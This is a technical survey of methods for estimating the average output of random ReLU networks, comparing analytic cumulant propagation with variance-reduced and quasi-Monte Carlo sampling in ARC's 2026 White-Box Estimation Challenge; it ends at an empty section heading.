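# Variance-reduced and hybrid sampling for estimating the average output of a neural network

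## The estimation problem and the cost of plain sampling

A neural network maps a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers, so random inputs give random outputs. The average of each output is one of the simplest things to want to know about the network, but with more than one hidden layer it has no usable closed form and must be approximated. Plain sampling, or Monte Carlo, runs the network on many independent random inputs and averages the outputs. Alternatively, one can estimate the average analytically, without running the network on any input, by using the weights to approximate how the input distribution changes from layer to layer and taking the average from the distribution at the last layer.

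Sampling is the default way to estimate a network's average output in machine learning. But Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that an analytic estimate can reach the same accuracy with less computation when the network is wide and its weights are random. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. ARC then opened the problem to the public in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026 (the ARC challenge), which it ran with the competition platform AIcrowd. Plain sampling is the weakest sampling method, though, and statisticians have spent decades improving on it, so a method that beats plain sampling may not beat the better samplers.

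### A fixed network and random inputs

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), about the simplest kind of deep network. Each has n neurons per layer (its width) and L hidden layers (its depth). A layer takes the n activations of the layer before it, multiplies them by an n × n matrix of weights W, and passes each result through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0):

h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), starting from h⁽⁰⁾ = x.

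The input x consists of n independent standard normal numbers. Wu and colleagues put one more weight matrix after the last ReLU. The contest leaves it out, which ARC says makes essentially no difference.

The weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is He initialization, a standard way to set a network's weights before training. About half of the values that reach the ReLU are negative, and setting them to zero halves the mean square. The factor of 2 in the variance compensates for this, so the average squared activation stays near 1 at any depth.

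The weights are drawn at random once, and after that they are fixed and known. The target is the mean of each output neuron of this particular network, taken over x alone. Physicists call this a quenched average. An annealed average would also run over the weights. Much of the theory of random networks concerns annealed averages, but using one here would make the problem trivial, because with a final linear layer, as in the ARC paper, the annealed mean of every output is exactly zero by symmetry. In a given network, the means differ from neuron to neuron, and an estimator has to find them. The randomness of the weights matters again only when researchers judge a method, because they average its squared error over many networks.

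### What plain sampling costs

If the output of one neuron has variance V over random inputs, the average of N independent outputs has variance V/N. The expected value of this average is the true mean, so its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between estimate and truth, is also V/N. The network's width and depth affect this error only by changing V. The typical error is the square root of the MSE and falls as 1/√N, so each additional correct decimal digit takes a hundred times as many samples.

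Each sample multiplies a vector by L matrices in turn, each with n² entries, which takes L·n² multiply-adds; the ReLUs add only L·n operations. The number of FLOPs (floating-point operations) depends on how a multiply-add is counted. Wu and colleagues count it as two, so each sample takes c = 2L·n² FLOPs. AIcrowd's *FLOP Counting Model*, the documentation for the contest's counting software, treated it as one. Reported FLOP counts for the same sampler can therefore differ by a factor of two. The simple sampler in AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas* sets N to the budget divided by L·n², so it would use twice its budget under Wu and colleagues' convention.

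With a total of C FLOPs to spend, N = C/c, and so

MSE = V/N = V·c/C.

The product V·c, variance times compute per sample, measures the efficiency of any sampler whose mean squared error falls as 1/N. A scheme that cuts the variance to a third but doubles the compute per sample is 1.5 times as efficient as plain sampling, while one that only halves the variance for the same extra compute is no more efficient.

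To compare networks whose outputs vary by different amounts, Wu and colleagues divide the MSE by V, the variance of a single forward pass, and call the result the variance-normalized MSE. Plain sampling with N samples has an expected MSE of V/N, so its expected variance-normalized MSE is exactly 1/N for any network. An estimator with a variance-normalized MSE of 1/5,000 is therefore as accurate as 5,000 plain samples, and it improves on plain sampling if it takes less compute than 5,000 forward passes. Wu and colleagues estimated the true means and V from 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, so the reference itself has an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ on this scale.

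For a network 256 wide and 8 deep, AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* gives an MSE of about 0.83 for an estimator that outputs only zeros. This MSE is the average squared mean of the output neurons. The average squared activation is about 1, so the variance V, which is the difference between the two, is about 0.17. Ten thousand samples then have an MSE of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, a typical error of 0.004 on outputs whose means are around 0.9, and take about 10 billion FLOPs.

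### One step of an analytic estimate

The basic step of an analytic estimate is a one-dimensional integral. Suppose that the value z entering a neuron is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Write z = m + s·t with t standard normal. The neuron is on when t > −m/s and contributes nothing otherwise, so

E[ReLU(z)] = ∫ (m + s·t) φ(t) dt over t > −m/s = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. With m = 0.5 and s = 1 the result is 0.698, well above the 0.5 that one would get by applying the ReLU to the mean. With m = −0.5 it is 0.198, because a neuron that is off on average is still on some of the time. The mean square follows in the same way, E[ReLU(z)²] = (m² + s²)·Φ(m/s) + m·s·φ(m/s), and subtracting the squared mean leaves the variance. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* traces the formula for the mean to a 1999 paper by Brendan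 Frey and Geoffrey Hinton.

The formula is exact in the first layer, because each z there is a weighted sum of independent normal inputs and is therefore normal, with m = 0 and s equal to the length of the neuron's row of weights, about √2. The neuron's mean is then s/√(2π), or about 0.56, and its variance is about 0.68. For a neuron in the second layer with incoming weights wⱼ, the mean of z is the sum of wⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ are the first-layer means. Mean propagation ignores correlations between the first-layer neurons, so it takes the variance of z to be the sum of wⱼ²vⱼ, where vⱼ are their variances. It then applies the formula to this mean and variance, and repeats the process through the last layer. This takes close to the same compute as one or two forward passes. Covariance propagation also tracks the full matrix of covariances between neurons, which requires a few n × n matrix multiplications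 per layer.

From the second layer on, both are approximations. The value z is now a weighted sum of n rectified numbers. By the central limit theorem, it is nearly normal when n is large, but the formula treats it as exactly normal. Mean propagation also ignores the correlations, which build up with each layer. These errors carry into the next layer's m and s, so the final estimate is off by a fixed amount that repeating the calculation doesn't reduce.

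Extra compute doesn't help here, since the calculation has no sample count to increase. Reducing the error requires a fuller description of the distribution, usually given by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departure from normality. Cumulant propagation tracks all cumulants up to a chosen order K. Mean propagation is roughly the K = 1 case (the ARC version also keeps one overall variance), and covariance propagation is the K = 2 case. Wu and colleagues find that the MSE shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows, and conjecture that with depth L included it is at most (L/n)ᴷ times a constant that depends on K.

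The amount of computation rises steeply with K. For a network 256 wide and 8 deep, the leading terms of the operation counts come to about 2 million FLOPs at K = 1, just under a billion at K = 2, and 37 billion at K = 3 in the version of the algorithm that needs the fewest operations. Some variants fall between these counts. On narrow networks, a higher K can make the estimate worse.

### Bias and variance

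Both kinds of error fit into one identity. For an estimate Y of a true mean μ, write Y − μ as (Y − E[Y]) + (E[Y] − μ), square it, and take the expectation. The cross term vanishes because Y − E[Y] averages to zero, which leaves

MSE = (E[Y] − μ)² + Var(Y),

or squared bias plus variance. The expectation here runs over the estimator's own random choices, with the network fixed. Plain sampling has no bias and a variance of V/N. An analytic estimate has no variance, and its MSE is all squared bias. Most of the better methods have some of each.

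An analytic estimate with squared bias b² is therefore as accurate as V/b² plain samples. For the contest's example estimators on the network of width 256 and depth 8, AIcrowd reports an MSE of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ for mean propagation at 2.7 million FLOPs, and about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for covariance propagation at 404 million. With V at 0.17, matching them would take some 230 and 4,600 samples, or about 240 million and 4.8 billion FLOPs. Plain sampling therefore needs roughly 90 and 12 times as many FLOPs as the analytic estimates. AIcrowd puts the advantage of mean propagation at about 10,000, reasoning that it matches the 1% accuracy of 10,000 samples. That looks too high, because the measured MSE corresponds to an error of about 3%, which takes far fewer samples to match.

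The error of plain sampling keeps falling past 4,600 samples, while the error of covariance propagation is fixed. At 65,000 samples, plain sampling has an MSE of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 14 times lower than that of covariance propagation. Even for a single network, which method is better depends on the available compute.

When an estimate is used repeatedly, independent sampling errors partly cancel, but a repeated bias does not. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be why, in a small training experiment, ordinary stochastic gradient descent did slightly better than training on their analytic estimate of the loss.

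### Why ARC wants to beat sampling

ARC is interested in failures too rare for testing to find. *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers the problem of estimating how often a detector for catastrophic outputs of an AI model would fire. Suppose it fires only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that training has the same weakness, because if a dangerous event never appears among the training samples, the resulting model doesn't account for it. An estimate computed from the weights might still account for the event. Work on random networks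 is a long way from this goal. ARC treats these networks as the base case of something like a proof by induction, in which the step to trained networks is still missing and likely to be much harder.

### The ARC challenge

The contest uses the task defined above. An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random network and a FLOP budget, and returns the mean of every neuron in every layer. Only the last layer counts towards the ranking. AIcrowd allows any method, including analytic methods, sampling and mixtures of the two. The warm-up round opened on 28 May 2026, Phase 1 ran from 18 June to 10 August, and Phase 2 closed on 17 October. The shape of the network changed each time, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The last three columns are calculated from the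 first two, at two FLOPs per multiply-add.

| Round | Width × depth | Budget per network (FLOPs) | FLOPs per sample | Samples within budget | Depth / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.05 × 10⁶ | about 65,000 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 4.19 × 10⁶ | about 65,000 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 2⁴¹ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹² | 3.36 × 10⁷ | 65,536 | 1/64 |

A plain sampler thus has about the same number of samples in every round. The rounds are very different for analytic estimates, because the conjectured error of cumulant propagation depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio was four times as high in Phase 1 as in the warm-up, then fell to an eighth of its Phase 1 value in Phase 2. AIcrowd explains that the organisers lowered it because variations on sampling had tended to do best in Phase 1, and they wanted to make methods like cumulant propagation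 more competitive. Results from different rounds are therefore hard to compare without knowing the depth and width of the networks.

The score of an entry on one network, with lower being better, is

score = MSE × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the compute used and B the budget. An entry that uses 30% of the budget has its MSE multiplied by 0.3. Below 10% the multiplier stays at 0.1, so there is no further reward for being cheap. An entry that goes over the budget gets zeros in place of its predictions, and a multiplier of 1. The final score is the average over many networks. (The contest's main page has an example with a floor of 0.5 and half the warm-up budget, but the organisers' later notices confirm 0.1.) In the warm-up data the reference means come from 10⁹ samples per network, enough to make their own error negligible beside that of an entry.

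The way C is measured has changed during the contest. In the first two rounds, entries could also compute outside the counting software, and AIcrowd converted the time this took into FLOPs at a fixed rate. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) reports that some participants packed two numbers into one double-precision operation, which then counted as no more than a single-precision one, and that others ran efficient sampling on many processor cores when only one was counted. From 24 July the software counted double-precision operations at twice the single-precision rate, and the organisers regraded the affected entries. Phase 2 prohibited uncounted computation altogether. Scores posted before these changes may partly reflect how computation was counted. Even when all computation is counted correctly, c can vary between samplers. A participant replying to AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate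 Available!* noted that the ReLU leaves many activations at zero, and that skipping them roughly halves the compute per sample.

For a pure sampler the scoring rule has an odd consequence. With N samples at c FLOPs each, C = N·c. As long as this is at least a tenth of the budget,

score = (V/N) × (N·c/B) = V·c/B.

The sample count cancels, so in any of the three rounds a plain sampler gets the same expected score from 6,500 samples as from 65,000, because the extra compute offsets the gain in accuracy. (Below the floor the score is 0.1·V/N, which gets worse as N falls.) Above the floor, a plain sampler can improve its score only by lowering V or c, so the contest ranks pure samplers by variance times compute per sample. The formula can also be used to estimate V from a known score. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), an entrant's write-up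 from Phase 1, lists a Monte Carlo reference score of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying this by B and dividing by 4.19 million FLOPs per sample implies a V of about 0.04 for networks 32 layers deep, compared with 0.17 at 8 layers.

The cancellation fails if a sampler is biased or needs a fixed amount of compute before it starts sampling. With squared bias b², the score above the floor is b²·N·c/B + V·c/B. The first term grows with N, so the sampler scores best by stopping at a tenth of the budget. An unbiased sampler that first uses F FLOPs on preparation, such as an analytic calculation, has a score of V·c/B + V·F/(N·B). This falls as N grows, so the sampler scores best by using the whole budget.

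## Antithetic pairs, stratification and exact conditioning

The classical ways to lower a sampler's variance all use something known exactly about the input distribution, such as its symmetry or the probability of a region. A single ReLU applied to a standard normal input x shows how they work. The output has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and mean square 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The average of two independent evaluations has half that variance, 0.170.

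### Antithetic pairs

The normal distribution is symmetric about zero, so −x is as likely as x, and the average of f(x) and f(−x) is an unbiased estimate of the mean. Any function is the sum of an even part, [f(x) + f(−x)]/2, and an odd part, [f(x) − f(−x)]/2. Averaging over the pair leaves the even part and cancels the odd part exactly. The two parts are uncorrelated, so V = V_even + V_odd. A pair has variance V_even, while two independent evaluations have V/2. At equal compute the gain is therefore

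V / (2·V_even) = 1/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between f(x) and f(−x). Pairs help if the odd part has more variance than the even part. If the function is purely even, f(−x) just repeats f(x) and half the compute is wasted.

For the ReLU, the even part is |x|/2, with variance (1 − 2/π)/4 ≈ 0.091, and the odd part is x/2, with variance 0.25. An antithetic pair cancels the odd part, so the variance of the mean of two evaluations falls from 0.170 to 0.091, a gain of 1.9. Every neuron in the first layer of a network gains this much. *Private-Safe Structural Monte Carlo for Wide Random ReLU MLPs*, a contest write-up, points out that one matrix product in the first layer serves both members of a pair, because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. With 32 layers, this saves about 1.6% of the total compute.

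Most of the gain disappears in deeper layers. To see why, let c be the cosine of the angle between the activation vectors that two inputs produce. In a wide random network, each layer changes c to

κ(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c·(π − arccos c)] / π.

An antithetic pair starts at c = −1, and κ(−1) = 0, because every first-layer neuron that is on for x is off for −x. Two independent inputs with 256 coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so they start at about c = 0. After one layer, then, an antithetic pair is where two unrelated inputs begin, and it stays one layer behind them. If c_L is the cosine for unrelated inputs after L layers, and the mean squared activation is 1, the output variance is 1 − c_L and the correlation is

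ρ = −(c_L − c_{L−1}) / (1 − c_L).

The correlation is −0.47 after one layer, as in the example. It weakens to about −0.15 after 8 layers and −0.05 after 32, because c_L approaches 1 in ever smaller steps. The corresponding gains are 1.18 and 1.05.

amalgonim (2026), in *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong*, a long write-up by a Phase 1 entrant, reports a correlation of −0.049 at the last layer of networks 256 wide and 32 deep. The agreement is closer than the theory deserves, since the same formula puts the output variance at 0.025 when the contest's figures imply about 0.04. In a direct comparison on 24 such networks, with 6,178 forward passes each, amalgonim measured a gain of only 1.007.

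Two other measurements differ, probably because of noise. A run by amalgonim on eight networks, with 97,894 inputs each, gave a ratio of 0.82, which is a loss. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, by another entrant, reports a gain of 1.33 on 100 networks with 5,000 samples each. When amalgonim reran one sampler on the same 100 networks with fresh random draws, the score varied with a standard deviation of 8%, so a ratio of two single runs is uncertain by about 11%. The plain sampler behind the 1.33 also had an MSE of 1.17 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the roughly 8 × 10⁻⁶ implied by a variance of 0.04. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entrants' write-ups, puts the gain at 1.007 to 1.05 and notes that an earlier claim that pairs lose was retracted.

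Breaking the variance down by polynomial degree helps to explain the other devices. A function of the input's direction splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. Averaging over all 256 outputs of eight networks, amalgonim estimated that degree 1 (the linear part) accounts for 24.5% of the variance and all odd degrees together for 55.8%. Degree 2 accounts for 18.1%, and even degrees from 4 upwards for 26.1%. Antithetic pairs remove the odd-degree parts, which make up more than half of the variance, but they also halve the number of independent draws, so the two effects nearly cancel.

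### Stratification

Stratification divides the input space into cells of known probability and fixes how many samples fall in each. Let cell k have probability p_k, and let f have mean μ_k and variance σ_k² within it. The law of total variance splits V into a part within cells and a part between them:

V = Σ p_k·σ_k² + Σ p_k·(μ_k − μ)².

Under proportional allocation, cell k receives N·p_k of the N samples. The estimate then has variance Σ p_k·σ_k² / N, which excludes the variance between cells and so never exceeds the variance of plain sampling. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance for a given set of cells by making the number of samples in each cell proportional to p_k·σ_k. The variance is then (Σ p_k·σ_k)² / N. The σ_k usually have to be estimated from a pilot run.

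Splitting the example's input at zero gives two cells of probability 1/2. The ReLU is always zero on the negative side and has mean 0.798 and variance 0.363 on the positive side. The variance within cells is 0.182 and the variance between them is 0.159. With two evaluations, one on each side, proportional allocation gives an estimator variance of 0.091, the same as the antithetic pair. Neyman allocation puts both evaluations on the positive side, since the other side has no variance, and lowers the estimator variance to 0.045.

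This doesn't carry over to 256 dimensions. Cutting every coordinate in half creates 2²⁵⁶ cells, and the contest budget allows about 2¹⁶ samples. With one sample per cell, that is enough to halve only 16 coordinates. Halving a coordinate removes 64% of the variance of a linear function of that coordinate, and 16 coordinates account on average for a sixteenth of the linear part of the variance. Since the linear part is about a quarter of the total, the variance falls by only around 1%.

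One could instead stratify on a few well-chosen projections of the input and leave the rest random. According to amalgonim, an approximation to the average linear response of a 256 × 32 network has only about five effective directions, so five projections might capture much of the linear part. The rest of the response is more widely spread, and amalgonim needed 117 of the 256 directions to account for 90% of the network's mean squared slope.

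Latin hypercube sampling removes the linear part without requiring us to find those directions. It divides each coordinate into N equally likely slices and places N points so that each slice contains exactly one. Each coordinate is then finely stratified, but independent random permutations determine how slices are combined across coordinates. The stratification removes almost all the variance of any sum of one-coordinate functions, including every linear function. Unlike pairing, it doesn't halve the number of independent draws. Removing 24.5% of the variance would give a gain of 1.32, but amalgonim measured 1.14 on 256 × 32 networks, which is still more than pairs achieve on their own.

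### Integrating the length exactly

Sometimes a formula can average out part of the randomness. Rao-Blackwellization, or conditioning, replaces f(x) with its conditional mean E[f(x) | T], where T is the part that remains random. By the law of total variance, this reduces the variance by the average of Var(f(x) | T), so it never adds variance. It is worthwhile if the conditional mean takes little computation.

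A ReLU network without biases allows this for the length of the input. Multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies every activation by c, so f(cx) = c·f(x), a property called positive homogeneity. A normal input is a length r times a direction u, and the two are independent. Therefore

E[f(x)] = E[r]·E[f(u)], with E[r] = √2·Γ((n + 1)/2) / Γ(n/2).

For n = 256, the mean input length is 15.984. The sampler rescales every input to this length without losing accuracy, since only the direction still needs sampling. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator* (skibidi toilet, 2026) uses the same factorization, but with a fixed set of directions.

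Fixing the input's length has a large effect in one dimension. The direction is a sign, so the ReLU of the rescaled input is either 0.798 or 0, and its variance is 0.159 instead of 0.341. Averaging over an antithetic pair then gives exactly 0.399 every time. In 256 dimensions, the length has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 around a mean of 16. Fixing it removes a variance of about E[f²]/(2n), or 0.002 when the mean squared activation is 1. This is around 1% of the output variance of a network 8 layers deep, and 5% at 32 layers, where the total variance is only about 0.04. Stratifying on the length could at best approach the same reduction.

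amalgonim likewise predicted a gain of 1.05 for the 32-layer networks. The measured gains were 1.044 in one test, 1.014 in the comparison on 24 networks, and 1.15 in a test on eight.

### Exact means in the first layer

The exact mean of a first-layer neuron is s/√(2π), where s is the length of its row of weights. *Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means*, an entrant's forum post, describes a program that uses this formula for the first-layer means it returns. This doesn't improve the estimates for the last layer, which decides the ranking.

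The correction must be propagated through the network to improve the last layer. amalgonim adds a constant to each first-layer neuron's sampled activations so that their average equals the exact mean, then continues the forward pass. This takes almost no compute. It introduces a small bias because later layers are nonlinear, but the error still fell, with a gain of 1.055, give or take 1.5%, on 40 networks with six random draws each. The sampler in this test already used pairs, inputs of fixed length and a lattice, one of the evenly spread point sets of quasi-Monte Carlo.

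An oracle test shows why the gain is small. In eight 256 × 32 networks, amalgonim set the sampled means at one layer to their true values, then continued the forward pass. Correcting the first layer reduced the final MSE by a factor of 1.11, correcting the ninth by 1.70, and correcting the seventeenth by 2.86. Every layer adds sampling error, mostly 2–4% of the total, so knowing the first layer's means exactly removes little of it. The formula is only approximate beyond the first layer.

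The first layer's full matrix of second moments, E[h_i·h_j], also has a closed form, based on the function κ above. Matching the sample to this matrix gave a further gain of 1.048 on 60 networks but also raised the charged compute by 5.4%. The version that amalgonim submitted scored worse.

### Whitening the inputs

The mean and covariance of a finite sample of normal inputs don't exactly match those of the distribution, and whitening transforms the sample so that they do. If the rows of a matrix X are N/2 independent inputs, with second-moment matrix G = XᵀX/(N/2), whitening replaces X by X·G^(−1/2). The new points and their negatives together have mean exactly zero and covariance exactly equal to the identity. N/2 must be at least the width n, or G has no inverse.

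*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 write-up, describes multiplying the first weight matrix by G^(−1/2) instead of transforming the points. Most of the extra work is then computing G. With antithetic pairs, this takes about as many operations as multiplying half the points by the first weight matrix, which is roughly what the identity for ReLU(−z) saves.

For a single ReLU, adding whitening to antithetic pairs reduces the variance per pair from 0.091 to 1/4 − 3/(4π) ≈ 0.011 in large samples. Whitening rescales the sampled values so that their mean square is exactly 1, which turns the paired estimate into the average of |x|/2 divided by the square root of the average of x². A sample with too many large values raises both averages, so most of the error cancels. Every neuron in the first layer benefits in the same way, because fixing the covariance of the inputs fixes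 the variance of every weighted sum of them.

In deeper layers, whitening removes the degree-2 part of the variance. After pairing, 44.2% of the original variance remains, and whitening reduces this to 26.1%. A pair takes two forward passes, so the expected gain from pairing and whitening over plain sampling is 1/(2 × 0.261) ≈ 1.9.

The measurements roughly agree. amalgonim found a combined gain of 2.02 on eight networks of shape 256 × 32, with 97,894 inputs each. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports a gain of 2.8 with 5,000 samples, but this is relative to the suspiciously poor plain run. If the plain MSE were 8 × 10⁻⁶, the gain would be 1.9.

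The gain may be smaller on wider networks with few samples. In Phase 2, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* used 4,038 whitened, paired inputs on networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep and had an MSE of 1.07 × 10⁻⁵. The wide-network formula for the output variance gives about 0.07 at this depth, so plain sampling should have an MSE of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, only about 1.6 times as large. A likely reason for the small gain is that G was very noisy, because there were only about two pairs per input dimension.

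Whitening makes each point depend on the whole sample, so the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, as *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* notes. The bias shrinks like 1/N, so its square shrinks like 1/N² and soon becomes negligible beside the variance. When amalgonim averaged 24 independent runs of a sampler that included whitening, 5.4% of the MSE remained; if the error had been all variance, 4.2% would have remained.

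### Why the gains do not multiply

How much each technique helps depends on what the sampler already does. All the gains below are for 256 × 32 networks and come from amalgonim.

| Device added | Already in the sampler | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Pairs | 2.46 |
| Whitening | Pairs, fixed length, lattice | 1.052 |
| Exact first-layer means | Fixed length, whitening | 1.40 |
| Exact first-layer means | Pairs, fixed length, lattice | 1.055 |
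| Fixed length | Nothing | 1.014 to 1.15 |
| Fixed length | Pairs, whitening | 1.018 |

The census lists whitening at 1.05, but that figure applies only to a sampler that already has a lattice. A good lattice gets the low-order moments of the sample nearly right, so whitening has little left to correct. Fixing the length also overlaps with whitening, which makes the average squared length of the inputs exact and so already removes most of the error due to varying lengths. Judged by their separate gains, whitening and the exact first layer appear to improve efficiency by a factor of 2.46 × 1.40, or about 3.4. But amalgonim's complete sampler, which also has pairs, a fixed length and a lattice, was only 1.755 times as efficient as plain sampling on 24 networks.

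Control variates, which subtract a correlated quantity with a known mean, also overlap with these methods. jamesrahenry (2026), in the closing update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, cites an entrant whose linear control variate gave an improvement factor of 1.42 with independent inputs but only 1.04 with an evenly spread point set. *Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means* gives the same explanation, that the control variate and the point set both remove the smooth, low-dimensional part of the variance.

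Two devices sometimes help more in combination than they do separately. Antithetic pairs do almost nothing for a plain sampler, but when amalgonim removed them from a whitened sampler and instead centred the inputs by subtracting their mean, the MSE rose by about half, even though there were twice as many independent draws. This is probably because ReLU(z)² + ReLU(−z)² = z². Whitening fixes the average of z² for every first-layer neuron, so adding pairs also fixes the neuron's mean squared activation, which centring does not do.

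## Quasi-Monte Carlo: evenly spread inputs

Latin hypercube sampling spreads the inputs evenly along each coordinate but combines the coordinates at random. Quasi-Monte Carlo (QMC) is meant to spread them evenly over several coordinates at once. It replaces the independent random inputs with a designed set of N points in the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. The inverse normal distribution function then turns each point u into a network input x, with xⱼ = Φ⁻¹(uⱼ), and the estimate is still the average of the N outputs. Hickernell, Lemieux and Owen liken the method to a very intense form of stratification.

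### Discrepancy and the nominal error rate

Discrepancy measures how unevenly a set of points fills the cube. For any box with one corner at the origin, compare the fraction of the points inside it with its volume. The star discrepancy D* is the largest gap over all such boxes. The Koksma-Hlawka inequality turns it into a bound on the error:

|estimate − true mean| ≤ V_HK(f) · D*.

The Hardy-Krause variation V_HK(f) measures how much f varies. For a smooth function of one variable, it is the integral of |f′|. With more variables, it also includes the integrals of the absolute values of the mixed derivatives, which are taken once in each of several variables.

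The best known point sets have a discrepancy of order (log N)ᵈ⁻¹/N. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause* (2024) gives the convergence rate of QMC as about 1/N, up to factors that depend on the dimension. Plain sampling has a typical error of order 1/√N, so its MSE falls as 1/N, compared with about 1/N² for QMC. In one dimension, for example, the average of u over N equally spaced points with one shared random offset has a variance of 1/(12N²), compared with 1/(12N) for independent points, so 100 spaced points give the same variance as 10,000 independent ones.

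In 256 dimensions, the logarithmic factor makes the bound useless at realistic sample sizes. The expression (log N)²⁵⁵/N keeps growing until N reaches about 10¹¹¹, far more than the contest's 65,000 points. QMC could therefore do better or worse than plain sampling.

### Effective dimension

QMC nevertheless often works well on financial problems with hundreds of variables. The usual explanation starts from the ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition, which splits a function into 2ᵈ uncorrelated parts, one for each subset of the variables:

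f(x) = μ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Here fⱼ is the mean of f given xⱼ, minus μ. The part fⱼₖ is the mean of f given both xⱼ and xₖ, minus μ, fⱼ and fₖ. Higher-order parts are defined the same way. The variances of the parts add up to V. The error of the estimate is also the sum of the errors on the parts, and the error on fⱼₖ depends only on how the points are spread over coordinates j and k. Points that leave a 256-dimensional cube almost empty can still cover most pairs of coordinates evenly.

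The effective dimension of f is the smallest s for which the parts of f that depend on at most s variables together make up at least 99% of its variance. An alternative definition is the smallest number of leading variables that account for at least 99% of the variance on their own. If the effective dimension is low, a point set only needs good low-dimensional projections.

Random networks do badly on both definitions. Their weights follow the same distribution for every input, so no small group of coordinates dominates. Choosing better coordinates doesn't help much either. When amalgonim rotated a lattice to line up with the network's most sensitive directions, the lattice's gain over plain sampling fell from 1.45 to between 1.24 and 1.39.

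The breakdown by polynomial degree in the previous section gives an idea of how many inputs interact, because a term of degree k involves at most k inputs. In a 256 × 32 network, degrees 1 and 2 make up 42.6% of the variance. The other 57.4% has degree 3 or higher, and most of it presumably involves at least three inputs at once. The 256 inputs form 32,640 pairs but 2.8 million triples, far too many for 65,000 points to balance. If a point set removed degrees 1 and 2 completely and did no better than independent draws on the rest, its gain would be 1/0.574, or 1.74.

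### Kinks and preintegration

The Koksma-Hlawka bound also requires finite variation, which ReLU networks don't have. Griewank, Kuo and colleagues (2017) point out in *High dimensional integration of kinks and jumps* that a function with a straight kink at an angle to the axes lacks the required mixed derivatives even in two dimensions, and that in three or more its variation is generally infinite. A network's first layer alone has 256 such kinks.

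One remedy is preintegration, which integrates exactly over one variable before applying QMC to the others. For example, if x₁ is standard normal and g is a smooth function of the other variables, integrating max(x₁ + g, 0) over x₁ gives the ReLU mean formula g·Φ(g) + φ(g), which has no kink. The same step also removes jumps. Griewank and colleagues tested it on a 256-variable option-pricing problem whose payoff jumps, using 4,096 to 65,536 scrambled Sobol points. Preintegration improved the typical error rate from N^−0.6, slightly better than plain Monte Carlo's N^−0.5, to close to N^−1.

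Preintegration needs a variable in which the function behind the kink always increases. *Analysis of preintegration followed by quasi-Monte Carlo integration for distribution functions* (2021) explicitly assumes this, and *Preintegration is not smoothing when monotonicity fails* (2021) deals with functions that violate the assumption. Networks generally violate it, because raising one input raises some first-layer neurons and lowers others. Integrating over the length of the input, as in the previous section, is a preintegration, but it smooths nothing in a network without biases, because each neuron is either on or off along a whole ray from the origin and the ray never crosses a kink.

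A sampler also cannot treat the kinks as a few isolated surfaces. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the entrant trim_qewas found a median distance of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ from a random input to the nearest kink, for inputs of length about 16. The same entrant found 10–16% of the variance at polynomial degrees of 7 and above, which is typical of functions with kinks.

### Scrambled Sobol points

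The Sobol construction computes coordinate j of point k by multiplying the binary digits of k by that coordinate's fixed matrix of zeros and ones, modulo 2, and reading the result as a binary fraction. The matrices place exactly one of the first 2ᵐ points in each of 2ᵐ equal intervals along every coordinate. In a well-matched pair of coordinates, the first 16 points also fall one per cell in both a 4 × 4 grid and a 2 × 8 grid. This balance weakens as the number of coordinates grows. With 2¹⁶ points in 256 dimensions, it holds only for projections onto a few coordinates.

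Owen scrambling randomizes the points but keeps their balance. For each coordinate, it swaps the two halves of the interval with probability 1/2, then does the same with the two quarters of each half, independently for each half, and continues with smaller and smaller intervals. Each point is then uniform on the cube, so the estimate is unbiased. For smooth functions, the MSE falls nearly as fast as 1/N³. For other functions, the MSE eventually falls faster than 1/N, but at a given N it can exceed that of plain sampling by a factor that may grow exponentially with dimension.

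The first unscrambled point is all zeros, which Φ⁻¹ sends to minus infinity, and PyTorch and SciPy developers discussed dropping it. Owen (2020) showed that dropping even one point can spoil a scrambled set's balance and increase its error by a factor roughly proportional to √N. Scrambling moves the first point away from zero, so there is no need to drop it.

### Lattices with a random shift

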